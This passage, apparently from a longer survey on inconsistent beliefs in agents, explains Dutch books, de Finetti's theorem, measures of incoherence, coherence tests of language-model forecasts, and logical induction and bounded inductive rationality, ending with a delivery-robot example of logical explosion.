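| Local change | Conclusions that need beliefs outside the search | Depends on how far the search spreads, and the agent can stop it early | It checks the beliefs near the news. | The arrival of news |
| Active logic | Further conclusions from two sentences known to conflict | One round of inference per step | A sentence and its negation are current at the same step. | The recorded contradiction and the two suspended beliefs |
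| Depth-bounded logic | Conclusions that need more nested cases | Polynomial at a fixed level, for sentences in a suitable form | Its reasoning reaches one within the limit. | The collapse that follows, since it then believes everything |
| Fragmentation | Conclusions that combine fragments | Reasoning within the active fragment | A question requires two fragments at once. | The need to answer that question |

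## When incoherent beliefs can be exploited

An agent that keeps its contradictory beliefs apart still acts on them, and someone else may be able to profit from the contradiction. The standard test is the *Dutch book*, a set of bets that are each fair according to the agent's credences but together lose the agent money whatever happens. Frank Ramsey mentioned the idea in passing in 1926, and Bruno de Finetti made it into a theorem in 1937.

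### De Finetti's theorem

A one-dollar bet on p pays $1 if p is true and nothing if p is false. An agent with credence 0.6 in p should consider 60 cents a fair price for buying or selling the bet. By de Finetti's theorem, a bookmaker can make a Dutch book against a finite list of credences if and only if they are incoherent.

Suppose an agent has the incoherent credences from the section on computation: 0.6 in p, 0.6 in q and 0.1 in p ∧ q. A bookmaker sells the agent bets on p and q for 60 cents each and buys a bet on p ∧ q from it for 10 cents, so the agent has spent a net $1.10.

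| What is true | The agent collects | The agent pays out | Overall result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both p and q | $2 | $1 | It loses 10 cents. |
| Only one of them | $1 | Nothing | It loses 10 cents. |
| Neither | Nothing | Nothing | It loses $1.10. |

The easier half of the theorem is that coherent credences are safe. *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency* notes that this follows from considering expected values. Suppose the agent raises its credence in p ∧ q to 0.3. Its credences now match an assignment of probabilities: 0.3 that both are true, 0.3 that only p is, 0.3 that only q is, and 0.1 that neither is. On this assignment, a bet on p at 60 cents gains 40 cents with probability 0.6 and loses 60 cents with probability 0.4, so its average gain is zero. The same is true of every bet at the agent's prices, and therefore of any combination of them. A combination that lost money in every situation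 would have a negative average gain, so none exists. The bookmaker's three bets would now leave the agent 10 cents better off unless p and q were both false.

### Bets on inconsistent beliefs

The theorem is about credences, so it does not directly cover inconsistent full beliefs. The historian's 459 claims and her preface belief are inconsistent, but her credences in them are coherent. If she bets at prices that match those credences, no bookmaker can guarantee that she loses money.

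She is guaranteed to lose money if she treats each of her 460 beliefs as certain and, for each one, pays a dollar for a bet that returns a dollar if the belief is true. She spends $460, but at most 459 of the beliefs can be true, so she loses at least a dollar. A bookmaker who raises the stakes or repeats the offer can take all her money.

Whether a bookmaker can exploit an agent's inconsistent beliefs depends on how much the agent pays to bet on them. Suppose an agent has n beliefs, of which at most n − 1 can be true, and pays t dollars for a bet on each that returns $1 if the belief is true. It spends nt dollars and collects at most n − 1, so it is certain to lose money when n is less than 1/(1 − t). For example, an agent that pays 90 cents each for bets on "Ann is taller than Bo", "Bo is taller than Cy" and "Cy is taller than Ann" spends $2.70 and gets back at most $2. If an agent has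 coherent credences and believes only claims with a credence of at least t, it cannot have an inconsistent set of fewer than 1/(1 − t) beliefs. So if an agent pays its threshold price for a bet on anything it believes, a bookmaker can exploit only those inconsistencies that coherent credences would never have produced.

Fragmentation can leave an agent open to exploitation even if each fragment is coherent. Lewis's two fragments disagreed about whether the railway near Nassau Street ran within 40 degrees of east–west. Suppose he would have paid 90 cents for a bet that it did when he was walking along the street, and sold the same bet for 10 cents when he was on the train. A bookmaker who met him in both places could have made 80 cents without knowing which way the railway ran. In a passage about this kind of fault, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*,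 Ramsey wrote that such a person's choice "would depend on the precise form in which the options were offered him".

### What a bookmaker needs

An incoherent agent loses money only if someone finds the incoherence, offers the right bets and gets the agent to accept them all.

Finding the incoherence can be as hard for the bookmaker as for the agent, because testing credences for coherence is NP-complete. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, points out that the search takes only polynomial time for a bookmaker who combines at most a fixed number of claims. If an agent has credences in 1,000 claims, there are about 166 million groups of three to check, but about 2.6 × 10²³ groups of ten, which is too many to go through. An agent that was certain of all ten entries in the impossible school timetable would be safe from any bookmaker who combined nine or fewer of them.

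The bookmaker has an advantage because it needs to find only one incoherence, while the agent would have to remove them all. But the agent can protect itself from bookmakers with limited computation by checking the small groups. The next section describes logical induction, which develops this idea.

A bookmaker may also need to know a difficult logical truth. Suppose an agent has credence 0.5 in a mathematical conjecture that is in fact a theorem. Anyone who buys a one-dollar bet on it from the agent for 50 cents is certain to gain 50 cents, but a buyer who has no proof is gambling just as the agent is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits this point to Ralph Kennedy and Charles Chihara.

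To exploit the agent, an opponent must also take the right side of each bet. If someone had bought the bets on p and q from the agent and sold it the bet on p ∧ q, at the same prices, the agent would have been certain to gain at least 10 cents. The philosopher Alan Hájek calls such a set of bets a "Czech book". An incoherent agent is therefore at greater risk from an opponent who wants its money than from people who bet with it for other reasons.

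Finally, the agent can refuse a bet. The encyclopedia describes a person with $4 who needs $2 for the bus. He might accept either of two $2 bets, but not both, because then he might have to walk home. An agent that considers each new bet together with its earlier ones can often see that the next one would guarantee a loss. It has to check only the claims it has bet on, which may be a tiny part of what it believes.

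### Measuring incoherence

A bookmaker can double its sure profit by doubling every bet, so the profit alone does not measure how incoherent an agent is. In 2002, Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane proposed dividing the agent's guaranteed loss by a measure of the size of the bets. In the example with p and q, the agent loses at least 10 cents on three one-dollar bets, or about 3.3 cents per dollar staked.

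With this way of counting stakes, the largest sure profit has a simple interpretation. It equals the distance from the agent's credences to the nearest coherent ones, where distance means the largest change to any single credence. Dragonevskiy gives a short proof of this known result:

1. For any set of bets, the bookmaker's worst result over all situations is also its worst average result over all ways of assigning probabilities to those situations, because an average is never below the lowest value.
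2. By the minimax theorem of game theory, the bookmaker's best guaranteed profit is the same whether it chooses its bets before or after someone else chooses the probabilities.
3. If the bookmaker chooses last, it does best to put its whole stake on the credence that differs most from those probabilities. Its profit per dollar is then exactly that difference.
4. The person choosing the probabilities will therefore make the largest difference as small as possible, which gives the distance to the nearest coherent credences.

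Here the nearest coherent credences are about 0.567 in p, 0.567 in q and 0.133 in p ∧ q, each 0.033 from the agent's own. The result also proves the harder half of de Finetti's theorem, that incoherent credences always allow a sure profit. This follows because incoherent credences are some distance from every coherent list.

An agent therefore benefits from becoming more coherent even if it never becomes fully coherent. If it moves all three credences halfway towards the nearest coherent ones, the guaranteed loss falls by half, to 1.7 cents per dollar. Moving in a straight line towards coherent credences always reduces the loss at least in proportion to the distance moved. Glauber De Bona and Julia Staffel studied the benefits of approximate coherence in 2017.

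Other repairs can make the agent easier to exploit. Suppose it also has credence 0.4 in ¬p, and it resolves the conflict among its credences in p, q and p ∧ q by lowering its credence in p from 0.6 to 0.5. Its credences in p and ¬p now add up to only 0.9. A bookmaker can buy a one-dollar bet on each from the agent for 90 cents in total and collect a dollar whichever is true. That is a sure profit of 5 cents per dollar staked, up from 3.3 cents before the repair. An agent with limited resources has to repair one conflict at a time, so it can become more exploitable along the way.

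Becoming coherent can also make an agent more accurate. A common measure of accuracy is the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between a credence and the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0. Lower scores are better. Suppose an agent has credence 0.6 in p and 0.5 in ¬p. The closest coherent pair by this measure is 0.55 and 0.45. If p is true, switching to this pair reduces the total squared error from 0.41 to 0.405, and if p is false, from 0.61 to 0.605. Dragonevskiy explains, extending a result by Joel Predd and colleagues, that the improvement is guaranteed for any incoherent credences. But it can be very small. In this example, becoming coherent removes about 1% of the error that learning whether p is true would remove entirely.

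### Does a Dutch book show that the agent is irrational?

An agent that never meets a bookmaker may lose nothing by being incoherent, so some philosophers take the Dutch book to reveal a fault rather than a risk of losing money. On this reading, the agent's way of valuing bets is self-defeating, because the agent approves each bet in a set that is certain to lose money overall. The agent could discover this by examining its own credences, whereas an ordinary losing bet comes from not knowing some fact about the world. David Christensen went further and argued that the fault lies in the credences themselves, whatever the agent wants and whether or not it bets.

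The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts that there is a fault but doubts that it lies in the credences alone, because whether a bet is acceptable also depends on preferences, such as valuing every extra dollar equally. It also doubts that the fault is always irrational. Someone who has not heard that Fermat's Last Theorem has been proved might reasonably be less than certain of it. To be coherent in the strictest sense, they would have to be certain of every mathematical truth, which for most people would be a hopeless goal and a waste of effort. They could avoid the incoherence by having no opinion on the theorem, but ignoring the evidence they do have would hardly make them more rational.

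This seems right about hard logical truths, but it is a weaker excuse for incoherence the agent could easily find. An agent whose credences in p and ¬p sum to 1.1 can notice the problem with one addition. How much incoherence counts against an agent therefore depends partly on how much computation it would take to find.

### Betting tests of language models

Language models are easy to test this way because researchers can ask a model for thousands of probabilities and calculate what a bookmaker could win. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, did this for share price forecasts.

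They calculated the largest sure profit with a *linear program*, which finds the best value of a sum subject to linear limits. Let cᵢ be the model's probability for event i, and let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if event i happens in situation j and 0 otherwise. The bookmaker stakes an amount bᵢ on each event, with negative amounts for bets against it, and chooses the stakes to maximise its profit in the worst situation:

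profit = max over b of min over j of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − cᵢ), where Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1

The last condition limits the total stake to one dollar. The program covers every possible combination of bets on the events, so it detects any incoherence among the answers. It doesn't require data on what happened to the shares.

In one especially incoherent case, a model gave probabilities for the next day's return on a share, measured in units of the share's usual daily variation. It gave 0.4000 for a return between −1 and 0, and 0.3833 for a return between 0 and 1. Its probability for a return between −1 and 1 should have been the sum of these, 0.7833, but it gave 0.8167. The bookmaker buys a third of a unit of each narrow bet and sells a third of a unit of the wide one. Whatever the return is, the payouts cancel out and the bookmaker keeps a third of the gap, about 1.1 cents per dollar staked.

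The main test used 100 *stock-days*, each pairing one stock with one date between August and December 2025. Andrews and Sarkar showed each model the previous 60 daily returns without naming the company. They divided the next day's return into four ranges and asked about all 14 events these ranges can form, each in a separate session. Across 15 models and all variants of the test, they collected 365,100 answers.

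The most coherent model was GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025. A bookmaker could make an average of 0.2 cents per dollar from its forecasts, and at least one cent on 6 of the 100 stock-days. Rounding could account for at most 0.005 cents. The least coherent model, Mistral Small 3.2, would have lost about 20 cents per dollar. Much newer and more capable models, such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, were less coherent than GPT-OSS-120B, so greater capability did not guarantee greater coherence on this task.

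More coherent models also tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. But accuracy varied far less than coherence, with Brier scores ranging only from 0.197 to 0.216. Some models' training data may have included the actual returns, which would improve their accuracy. A forecaster can also be perfectly coherent without being at all accurate. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of one who is certain that every share will rise by exactly 150%.

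Forecasts were less coherent when the questions had more logical connections. Adding questions about two shares together to questions about each one raised a bookmaker's sure profit by about 0.24 cents per dollar. Extra questions can only give a bookmaker more opportunities, so this increase alone doesn't show that connected questions are harder. But when sets had the same number of questions, the more connected ones still allowed a larger profit, by 0.10 cents for two shares and 0.21 cents for two days.

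Irrelevant remarks had a larger effect, in some cases increasing incoherence tenfold. The person requesting the forecast might mention having had coffee that morning or having a phone battery at 70%. Two of the most harmful remarks were "I'm feeling really optimistic about this" and a statement that the person knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of around 70%. A number like this could cause incoherence by pulling every answer in the same direction. If a model moves closer to 70% for both an event and its opposite, the two probabilities will add up to more than 1.

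GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer on all five attempts 95% of the time, so chance variation explains little of its incoherence. Its incoherence almost disappeared when all 14 questions were in one prompt.

### Consistency checks and accuracy

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, had earlier tested whether models' forecasts followed ten rules of probability. They counted a set of answers as a failure if it was at least as inconsistent as giving the Republicans and the Democrats a combined 110% chance of winning the US presidency. OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, failed more than half the time when forecasting an event and its negation, and did no better when answering the same question worded in two different ways.

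Some consistency checks predicted which models forecast well much better than others. One of the best tested whether the probability of A, multiplied by the probability of B given A, equalled the probability of both. Violations of this rule had a correlation with Brier scores of 0.92 on questions from forecasting websites and 0.71 on questions from news articles. For the negation check, which tests whether the probabilities of A and not-A sum to one, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so passing a simple check may be weak evidence of accuracy.

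Paleka and colleagues also tried to improve forecasts by making them more coherent. They asked a model several related questions, adjusted the answers until a bookmaker could not profit from them, and used the adjusted answer to the original question as the forecast. The adjusted forecasts were more coherent under the rules used to adjust them, but not reliably under other rules, and they were not reliably more accurate.

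This is consistent with the guaranteed improvement in the Brier score, because that guarantee covers the total error over all the related questions. In the earlier example, the agent lowered its credence in p from 0.6 to 0.55. If p is true, this answer gets worse, and the total error falls only because the answer about ¬p improves by more. A forecaster who only cares about the original question may gain nothing.

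Training models to forecast accurately seems to improve their coherence more than training them for coherence improves their accuracy. Andrews (2026) reports in *Revealed Rationality* that when Nikhil Chandak and colleagues trained a model on the outcomes of real forecasts, it also became more coherent on the checks by Paleka and colleagues, although they had not trained it for coherence. Dragonevskiy trained small models directly against a bookmaker. The sure profit from bets on a claim and its negation fell about a hundredfold, but half the training runs produced models that gave uninformative answers. Adding a reward for calibration, meaning that about 70% of the claims given a probability of 70% should be true, fixed this in the smaller models. A larger model became almost perfectly coherent partly by becoming nearly certain about most questions.

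### One conversation or many

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) compared answers from separate chats with answers from a single chat. One question was whether an upcoming Spider-Man film would score 95% or higher on the review site Rotten Tomatoes. A coherent model must give a score of 90% or higher at least as high a probability.

When the models answered in separate chats, a bookmaker could exploit their answers in more than half the cases for almost every combination of model and rule. Within a single chat, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one case in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. These models can apparently apply the rules of probability but have nothing that keeps their answers consistent between chats. In this respect they resemble a fragmented agent, with each chat as a fragment.

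Dragonevskiy argues that the way language models learn can cause this kind of conflict. Suppose half the training text comes from authors who assert a claim and half from authors who deny it, and the two groups write in different styles. A model that predicts the text perfectly will give the claim a higher probability when a question resembles the first group's style. If it gives 60% in one style and 40% in the other, a bookmaker can buy a $1 bet on the claim from the model for 40 cents and sell it back for 60, for a sure profit of 20 cents. More data or a larger model would not help, because the answers are already perfect predictions of the text. The argument assumes that a question's style is not evidence about the claim, which is reasonable if users just choose how to phrase their questions.

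It is less clear that answers should agree when a model plays different roles. Andrews suggests testing coherence within one role at a time, such as that of a weather forecaster. This is a sensible way to test whether the model reasons coherently, but it could miss a risk. If an insurance company used a model to set prices in thousands of separate chats, a customer could exploit differences between them, and the company would lose money even if each chat was coherent.

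### Losing money by changing one's mind

An agent can have coherent credences at every moment and still be exploitable because of how it changes them. The philosopher Ian Hacking observed in 1967 that bets placed at a single moment cannot exploit such an agent, so a bookmaker has to place bets both before and after the change.

Suppose an agent has credence 0.6 that it will rain on Saturday. On Friday it will see a weather forecast, which it thinks is equally likely to be good or bad. Its credence in rain will then become 0.7 or 0.3, which average 0.5 and not the 0.6 it has now. A bookmaker who knows this makes three trades:

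1. Today, it sells the agent a one-dollar bet on rain for 60 cents.
2. Today, it pays the agent 50 cents for a promise to pay, on Friday, a dollar multiplied by the agent's credence in rain on that day.
3. On Friday, it buys a one-dollar bet on rain from the agent at the agent's new price.

On Friday, the agent pays out on its promise and receives the same amount for the bet. On Saturday, the two bets on rain cancel out. The agent has lost 10 cents, whatever the forecast and the weather.

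Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models*, calculate the most an agent can lose this way over one update. Let D be the largest difference, for any event, between the agent's current probability and the average of the probabilities it expects to have after the update. If the agent must always be able to cover what it might owe, the largest share of its wealth that a bookmaker can be certain of taking is D/(1 + D). Here D is 0.1, so the agent can lose about 9% of its wealth. Since D is at most 1, no method of updating guarantees a loss of more than half the agent's wealth in one round, although a bookmaker might be able to exploit the agent again in later rounds.

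Incoherent updating can also harm an agent when there is no bookmaker. Reason and colleagues studied statistical models that choose which data to collect next. Several standard formulas measure how informative new data would be, and they give the same answer if the model is coherent. Across eight approximate models, two of these formulas led to different choices in 26% to 80% of decisions. The harm from a disagreement depended on how accurate the model was and had no correlation with how incoherent it was. In another experiment, a model did worse with one formula than with randomly chosen data, but with a different formula it did almost as well as an exactly coherent model. So the designers of an incoherent agent can sometimes avoid most of the harm without making the agent coherent.

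### What stated probabilities show about belief

The betting tests of language models measure answers, and a model's answers may not match the probabilities that guide its actions. Smolin and Wilder tested this by comparing each model's stated probability with the degree of belief they inferred from all its answers and decisions. For the best models, the stated probability alone had over 90% of the predictive power of the inferred belief, but it was much less informative for weaker models.

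Weaker models also acted differently when the researchers described the same decision as a bet, often requiring a higher degree of belief before they accepted. A bookmaker could therefore find a Dutch book in a weak model's stated probabilities, but the model might refuse the bets. The strongest models mostly acted the same under both descriptions, so their stated probabilities are better evidence of which bets they would accept.

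A model's answers can also be coherent even if its beliefs are not. When a model has just written that an event has a probability of 0.4, it can subtract to get 0.6 for the event not happening, without consulting any other belief about the event. This might explain part of the improvement that Filbry and colleagues found within single chats. Asking in separate chats prevents the model from copying its earlier answers, but the answers may then come from different lines of reasoning. To find out whether a model's beliefs are incoherent, and not only its answers, researchers would need to offer it linked bets during a task and see which it accepts.

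## Logical induction: incoherent at each moment, unexploitable in the long run

An agent with limited computation cannot be fully coherent about mathematics, because coherence would require it to be certain of every mathematical truth. It would need to be as sure of the 87,653rd digit of π as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) makes the more general point that following the laws of probability takes computation.

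*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposes a weaker standard that such an agent can meet. By de Finetti's theorem, only coherent credences are safe from every Dutch book, including those that a bookmaker could find only by proving a very hard theorem. Logical induction requires only that no bookmaker who computes in polynomial time can make unlimited profits over time while risking a limited amount, though such a bookmaker may make some money.

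### The market and its traders

The set-up resembles a stock market with one stock for every sentence of a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic. A share in a sentence is a one-dollar bet that the sentence is true. Each day the reasoner sets a price between 0 and 1 for every sentence. This price is its credence, and it has to buy or sell any number of shares at that price. There are two other components:

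- A *deductive process* is a program that proves more and more sentences. By day n it has produced a finite set Dₙ, and it never withdraws a sentence. For example, Dₙ could contain every theorem with a proof of at most n characters from the Peano axioms, a standard set of axioms for whole numbers.
- A *trader* is a program that decides each day how many shares of which sentences to buy and sell. Its orders can depend on all prices so far, including that day's, but they must vary continuously with those prices. It has to write out its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n.

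The deductive process may never settle some sentences, so we need a way to value shares that have not paid out. Call an assignment of true and false to all sentences *plausible* on day n if it respects "and", "or" and "not" and makes everything in Dₙ true. Let Tᵢ be the shares and cash that a trader gains or gives up on day i, and let W(T₁ + ... + Tₙ) be the value of its total holdings under assignment W. The trader *exploits* the prices if the set

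{ W(T₁ + ... + Tₙ) : n ≥ 1 and W is plausible on day n }

is bounded below but not bounded above. A reasoner satisfies the *logical induction criterion*, and is called a *logical inductor*, if no polynomial-time trader exploits its prices.

Suppose a reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. Until the sentence is proved, the trader could appear to have lost everything it has spent, which is a limited amount. After that, it gains 50 cents a day forever, so it exploits the prices. A gambler who kept doubling the stakes on unproved guesses would not exploit them, because the gambler's possible losses would have no limit.

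A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody can ever prove. Suppose the axioms prove p ∨ q but settle neither p nor q. A trader buys ten shares of p at 20 cents each and ten of q at 30 cents each, for $5. Once the deductive process proves p ∨ q, these shares are worth at least $10 under every plausible assignment. So a trader can correct an incoherence without knowing which of the sentences is true.

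### Pricing a distant digit of π

Let sₙ be the sentence "the digit of π at position f(n) is a 7", where f grows too fast for anyone to calculate the digit by day n. Garrabrant and colleagues assume that no efficient method can predict these digits better than chance, so that about a tenth of the sentences in any efficiently chosen selection are true.

If the reasoner kept pricing sₙ at 5 cents on day n, a trader could buy a share each time all its earlier bets had been settled. A thousand shares would cost $50 and pay about $100, and the trader could repeat this without limit. If the price stayed at 15 cents, the trader could sell shares instead. The price of sₙ on day n therefore has to approach 10 cents as n grows. Once the deductive process calculates a digit, the price of the sentence about that digit moves towards $1 or zero.

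Ten cents is a sensible price for a reasoner that has not yet calculated the digit, but it is not coherent, because the axioms already determine the digit and a coherent reasoner would have credence 0 or 1. The reasoner also learns to make its prices for "the digit is a 0", "the digit is a 1" and so on add up to about $1, since otherwise a trader could profit by buying or selling one share of each.

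### How the algorithm sets its prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor exists by constructing one. On each day n, their algorithm does the following:

1. **List the traders.** It goes through every pair of a program and a polynomial, and runs each program for the number of steps its polynomial allows. A program that produces no valid strategy in time makes no trades. Every polynomial-time trader appears somewhere on this list, and on day n the algorithm uses the first n entries.
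2. **Cap their losses.** It makes a copy of each trader for each budget of 1, 2, 3 or more dollars, and scales down the copy's orders so that it can't lose more than its budget under any plausible assignment.
3. **Combine them.** It adds all the orders together, giving the copy of trader k with budget b a weight of 1/2ᵏ⁺ᵇ. With these weights, all the copies together can lose at most $2. If any trader on the list could exploit the prices, the combined trader could too, because it would receive a fixed fraction of that trader's unlimited profit and lose at most $2 on the rest.
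4. **Choose prices that leave the combined trader almost nothing to gain.** It searches for prices at which the combined trader can make at most 1/2ⁿ dollars that day, whatever is true.

The limits in step 4 add up to less than $1 over all days, so the combined trader never exploits the prices, and neither does any trader on the list.

Brouwer's fixed-point theorem shows that suitable prices exist. The proof uses an adjustment that raises the price of everything the combined trader wants to buy and lowers the price of everything it wants to sell, while keeping prices between $0 and $1. The trader's orders vary continuously with the prices, so the theorem guarantees a set of prices that this adjustment leaves unchanged. At those prices, the combined trader buys only what costs $1 and sells only what costs nothing, so it can't profit. For example, if one trader orders 2 × (0.6 − price) shares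 of a sentence and another orders 0.3 − price, where a negative order is a sale, then at a price of $0.50 the first buys 0.2 shares and the second sells 0.2, so the combined order is zero.

Without continuity, such prices might not exist. For example, a sentence could be true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. A trader that bought below 50 cents and sold at 50 cents or above would profit whatever price the reasoner chose.

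### What follows from the criterion

Most of the results have the same form of proof: if a reasoner lacked the property, an efficient trader could exploit it.

The price of every sentence converges to a limit. If a price kept moving from below 40 cents to above 60 and back, a trader that never held more than one share could buy low, sell high and gain at least 20 cents each time.

In the limit, the prices form a probability distribution over the assignments of true and false to sentences that are consistent with the axioms. The prices of theorems approach $1, and the prices of refutable sentences approach zero. Sentences that the axioms don't settle end up with prices strictly between the two. If the price of one of them fell towards zero, a trader could buy one share at 50 cents, another at 25 cents, another at 12.5 cents, and so on. It would never spend more than a dollar in total, but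 it would accumulate unlimited shares in a sentence that might be true.

**Learning patterns before proofs arrive.** If a polynomial-time program can write out a sequence of theorems, one for each day, the reasoner's price for the nth theorem on day n approaches $1, however long the proofs are. For example, suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2 but takes longer and longer to run, and the axioms can't prove that its output is always one of these. The reasoner still learns to expect one of the three outputs on each new input, long before the deductive process finishes running the program. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the reasoner to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who came to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved results after checking enough of them.

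The same result applies to theories with hidden contradictions. If a polynomial-time program lists only inconsistent theories, the reasoner learns to assign a high probability to "theory n is inconsistent" by day n, even if finding the shortest derivation of a contradiction would take far longer.

**Calibration.** Among sentences priced at about 80 cents, about 80% turn out to be true, provided that this proportion converges. It may not converge if, for example, the sentences come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and one unpredictable digit per block determines whether its sentences are all true or all false. Fifty cents is a reasonable price for each sentence, but after a long true block the reasoner will look badly calibrated.

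If the axioms can describe computer programs, the reasoner can also price sentences about itself. It learns its current prices to within a shrinking margin of error. For sentences of the form "the price of this sentence on day n is below 80 cents", its price on day n approaches 80 cents as n grows, so closely that no efficient trader can tell whether it is above or below.

A logical inductor's price on day n also approaches the price it expects to assign later, whether on day n+1 or day 2ⁿ. In the long run, this protects it from efficient bookmakers who would exploit a predictable change of mind, as in the rain example. A later section considers whether this kind of self-trust could help an agent that modifies itself.

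Garrabrant and colleagues assume consistent axioms when they prove these properties. If the deductive process ever produced a contradiction, no truth assignment would be plausible from that day on. No trader could then count as exploiting the reasoner, so any prices would satisfy the criterion. This resembles explosion in classical logic, where a contradiction implies every statement. A logical inductor can have incoherent credences, but an agent with inconsistent stored beliefs could not use them as its axioms until it had repaired or isolated the contradiction.

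### What the criterion does not guarantee

The criterion places no restriction on the prices on any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor is still a logical inductor if we change its prices on finitely many days, for example by setting every price to zero on day 23. So a logical inductor might price q at 1 cent and p ∧ q at 12 cents on day 17. A bookmaker could then buy a share of q, sell a share of p ∧ q, and be certain of at least 11 cents.

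A trader's total winnings are limited, but the limit can be enormous. Given the algorithm's weights, a trader with budget b at position k on the list can win at most 3 × 2ᵏ⁺ᵇ dollars from day k onwards. For the hundredth trader, with a budget of $1, this is about 7.6 × 10³⁰ dollars. The actual winnings might be far smaller, but the proof does not establish this.

There is also no useful guarantee of how quickly the prices improve. Suppose a program could calculate, for any sentence and any margin, a day after which the price would stay within that margin of $1 if the sentence were a theorem. We could then find out whether any sentence was a theorem by searching for a proof while watching its price. If it was not a theorem, its price would approach a limit below $1, so for a small enough margin we would see the price outside that margin after the calculated day. No program can decide which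 sentences of arithmetic are theorems, so no program can calculate these days.

The algorithm is also far too slow to run. It searches for prices by brute force and checks each candidate against every way the traded sentences could be true or false. Garrabrant and colleagues don't intend it for practical use, and compare it to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which no computer can carry out exactly but which has influenced practical methods. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* adds that the theory of logical induction does not estimate how much computation a reasoner needs for a given task, and sets no upper limit on what a reasoner with limited computation can do.

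### Unexploitable by whom?

A trader that is not limited to polynomial time can still exploit a logical inductor. If it could calculate each distant digit of π before the reasoner did, it could buy only when the digit was a 7, paying about 10 cents for a share worth a dollar. By waiting for each share to pay out before buying the next, it could make unlimited profits with very little risk.

Whether an agent is exploitable depends on which opponents we consider. Garrabrant and colleagues' construction also works with other limits on the traders. If traders have to run in time proportional to n², for example, the reasoner needs less computation but learns fewer patterns. In each case, the reasoner has to simulate the traders, so it uses much more computation than any one of them. The theory therefore gives little assurance that an agent can avoid exploitation by opponents that can compute more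 than it can.

Dragonevskiy considers another limited class of opponents, bookmakers who combine at most a fixed number of claims. Researchers can measure how much these bookmakers could win from an actual language model. They can't test the logical induction criterion this way, because no finite record of prices can violate it. But a low score on Dragonevskiy's measure shows only that the model's current answers fit together, not that the model will learn anything.

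Andrews recommends de Finetti's test for language models and sees the same principle in logical induction, but the two apply to different situations. In Andrews's tests, the researcher chooses events whose logical connections are known in advance, such as rain in Boston and rain in both Boston and New York. Logical induction is mainly useful when the connections are hard to find.

### From beliefs to choices

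A logical inductor sets prices but does not choose actions or decide which questions are worth thinking about. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) apply a similar idea to choices in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*. Their agent faces a sequence of decision problems, each with a finite set of options. For each problem, it picks one option, estimates its reward, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. It never learns what rewards the other options would have given.

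The agent also considers a class of hypotheses, such as all those that a program can compute within some time limit. In each round, a hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent is a *boundedly rational inductive agent* if it meets two conditions:

- **It does not overestimate.** In the long run, its average estimate is no higher than its average reward.
- **It has grounds for rejecting hypotheses.** The agent *rejects* a hypothesis in any round where the hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate. If it does this infinitely often, it must also test the hypothesis by following its recommendations in some rounds. As the rejections continue, the total reward in those tests minus the total promised must fall without limit.

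For example, suppose that in each round the agent can take either a sure payment x or the value of a distant binary digit of π. One hypothesis always recommends the sure payment and promises exactly x. The payment always matches the promise, so the agent can reject this hypothesis only finitely often, and the agent's estimates must eventually be at least x. Other hypotheses recommend the digit and promise slightly less than ½. If the agent can't predict the digits, these hypotheses do better than they promise when tested, so the agent's estimates must also approach at least ½.

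Because it can't overestimate, the agent has to earn at least the larger of x and ½ on average. To do this, it must almost always take the digit when x is below ½ and the payment when x is above ½, but it doesn't need coherent credences about π. For example, if x alternates between 0.3 and 0.6, the agent earns 0.55 on average.

The theory also covers a problem that leads an ideal reasoner into contradiction. One option gives a certain reward of ½. The other gives 1 if the agent's own program chooses the first option in this problem, and 0 otherwise. A deterministic agent that knew every logical truth would know which option it was going to choose, and would then prefer the other. A boundedly rational inductive agent has to take seriously the hypothesis that recommends the first option and predicts a reward of ½, because that prediction is always correct. Choosing the second option always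 gives 0, so the agent learns to choose the first almost every time.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if every problem includes an option that guarantees some amount, the agent learns to earn at least that amount on average. Declining a bet is always such an option, so the agent avoids Dutch books in the limit. The theory gives less definite results for games, where two such agents can settle on many different combinations of strategies.

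Logical uncertainty also matters when programs can read each other's code. *Math for AI safety* (2026) discusses FairBot, a program that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. Versions with limited computation either find a proof in time or don't. *Math for AI safety* presents logical induction as one way to assign probabilities to statements that a program has not yet proved or disproved.

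Like logical induction, the theory of Oesterheld and colleagues gives guarantees only in the long run. It also requires the agent to keep testing hypotheses that predict high rewards, though the tests can become rare. Such testing is reasonable when a bad choice loses at most one round's reward, but not when a single mistake could be permanent. The agent also tries to maximise only its reward in the current round and ignores how its choice affects later problems. An agent deciding whether to change its own goals would have to consider those effects.

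## How contradictory beliefs affect preferences and goals

A contradiction among an agent's beliefs does not automatically change its final goals. But the agent needs its beliefs to turn a goal into plans and choices, and sometimes to state what the goal is.

### When every action seems to work

Suppose a delivery robot wants to get a parcel to Leeds, and takes any action that it can prove will get the parcel there. If it believes both that its van is full and that its van is not full, and uses classical logic without restriction, it can prove that any action will work, including driving into a river. It therefore takes whichever action it considers first. The robot still has the same goal, but the goal no longer affects what it does, because it could prove the same for any goal.

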